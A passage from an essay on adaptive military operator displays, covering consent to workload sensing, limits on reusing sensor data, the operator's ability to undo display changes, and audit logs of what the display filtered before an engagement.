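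The usual argument for keeping a person in the final role is that someone has to be answerable. That is a good reason to name someone, but more than one person can be answerable. The people responsible for the database entry, the filter and the approval could each answer for their own part. They may then blame each other, so the division of authority needs to be in writing before the operation.

### Consent when the boss can give orders

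A display that responds to workload needs data from the operator's body or behaviour, and free consent to collect those data is hard to get in a military hierarchy. A sailor whose captain asks for volunteers to wear an EEG cap may reasonably take the request as an order. One who refuses may worry that others will think she has something to hide. Longo considers truly voluntary consent difficult in any workplace hierarchy, and the hierarchy on a warship is stricter than most.

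Limits that apply whether or not the operator consents would therefore protect her better than a signed consent form. The main limit should be on reuse, because data collected to prevent overload can later be used to rank, promote or discipline people. Pfister (2025), in *Human-Machine Collaboration and Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems*, cites Amazon, which monitored warehouse workers to assess their performance. The White House memorandum forbids the use of AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but this does little to protect operators from sensors that a commander has lawfully authorised.

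The data would also be a bad basis for promotion. In the earlier hypothetical six-hour watch with a workload classifier, an operator who was overloaded 1% of the time received about 97 overload alarms. At the same error rates, an operator who was never overloaded would receive about 90. A promotion board would learn almost nothing from comparing the two totals, and chance variation in a single week could easily lead it to rank the operators in the wrong order.

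Classifiers can also treat some people unfairly. Longo warns that models trained on typical users may misclassify people whose attention or senses work differently, who may then be supervised more closely or found unfit. Calibrating to each person would reduce this problem, but it would return if a board compared scores between people.

Some reuse of the sensor data is defensible. If the sensors show that an air-defence operator is falling asleep, her supervisor should know, and it would be irresponsible to risk the airfield to protect her privacy. But relieving her for the rest of the watch does not require an entry in her personnel file. A service could let supervisors check on an operator in person, act on the warning during that watch, and delete the sensor data soon afterwards. The service would benefit too, because operators who fear for their careers will find ways to loosen the electrodes.

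Operators should also be able to see when the display has adapted, why, and how to undo it. Longo points out that the software can infer the operator's state, but the operator has no comparable view of the software. In the convoy experiment, most participants did not mention the gaze-triggered cues as a difference between trials. A small label such as "simplified: high workload" would at least show operators that the display had changed.

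Operators find it harder to refuse a display change during an attack. The Army aviators in the cockpit experiment did better when the software asked before taking over a job, but each request also interrupts the operator. Before the watch, an operator could instead approve the changes the software may make, then undo any of them with one button. Honeywell's scheduler did not allow this.

The right to refuse a display change can also expose the operator to blame. Suppose she restores the full display and then misses a message in the clutter. An investigator will find that she rejected the help, although a false alarm may have triggered it. If refusing counted against her, she would accept every change to protect herself. A service that wants operators to press the undo button whenever they judge it necessary would have to treat pressing it as a normal part of the job.

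### A record of what the display hid

A modern system could keep a much fuller record than the Vincennes tapes, which lacked the captain's own console actions. For the helicopter case, a log of the display might read:

| Seconds | Event | Effect on the screen | Who or what caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Radar detects an aircraft | Track appears as "unknown" | Standard layout |
| 14 | Pilot's report arrives | None | Sender filter, which the commander approved the day before |
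| 40 | Workload estimate passes its limit | Routine messages move to a second screen | Adaptive software |
| 52 | Operator presses "restore" | Routine messages return | Operator |
| 81 | Operator fires | Track still reads "unknown" | Operator |

An investigator can see from the entry at 14 seconds that the report arrived 67 seconds before the operator fired. Without that entry, she would appear to have fired at an unidentified aircraft with time to spare. The entry at 52 seconds shows that she tried to get the full picture back. The "restore" button undid the software's change but left the commander's filter in place, a flaw that perhaps nobody had noticed before the incident.

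The log should save the labels and rankings exactly as they appeared. Chapa told the hearing that small changes in input can considerably alter a statistical system's output, and that recommendations from complex systems can be hard to reconstruct. If investigators ran the model again a month later on updated data, they might get a different ranking from the one the operator saw. Saving the original takes little storage, because each change adds only a few lines of text, far less than video would.

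Even a perfect log shows only what was on the screen. The pilot's report could have been visible for a minute without the operator taking it in. Eye tracking would help show whether the operator looked at it, but would add more data about the operator's body to the record. Investigators would also need to ask the operator, while remembering that the Vincennes crew sincerely recalled altitudes that the tapes contradicted.

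Logging can distort how operators work. An operator who expects an investigator to read her log may open every message for a second just to have it recorded as opened. Longo recommends using logs for learning as well as for blame, and separating overload or lack of skill from deliberate violations and from reasonable disagreement about the rules. In the helicopter case, the log would indicate a fourth kind of failure, a bad filter that the operator did not choose.

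The log also records when the software classified the operator as overloaded, so it needs the same limits on reuse as the sensor data. Investigators could have access after an incident, and researchers could study the logs with names removed, but promotion boards would have no access. The operator should be able to read her own log. Somebody outside the unit should hold the master copy, because otherwise the commander who approved the filter would control the evidence of what it hid.
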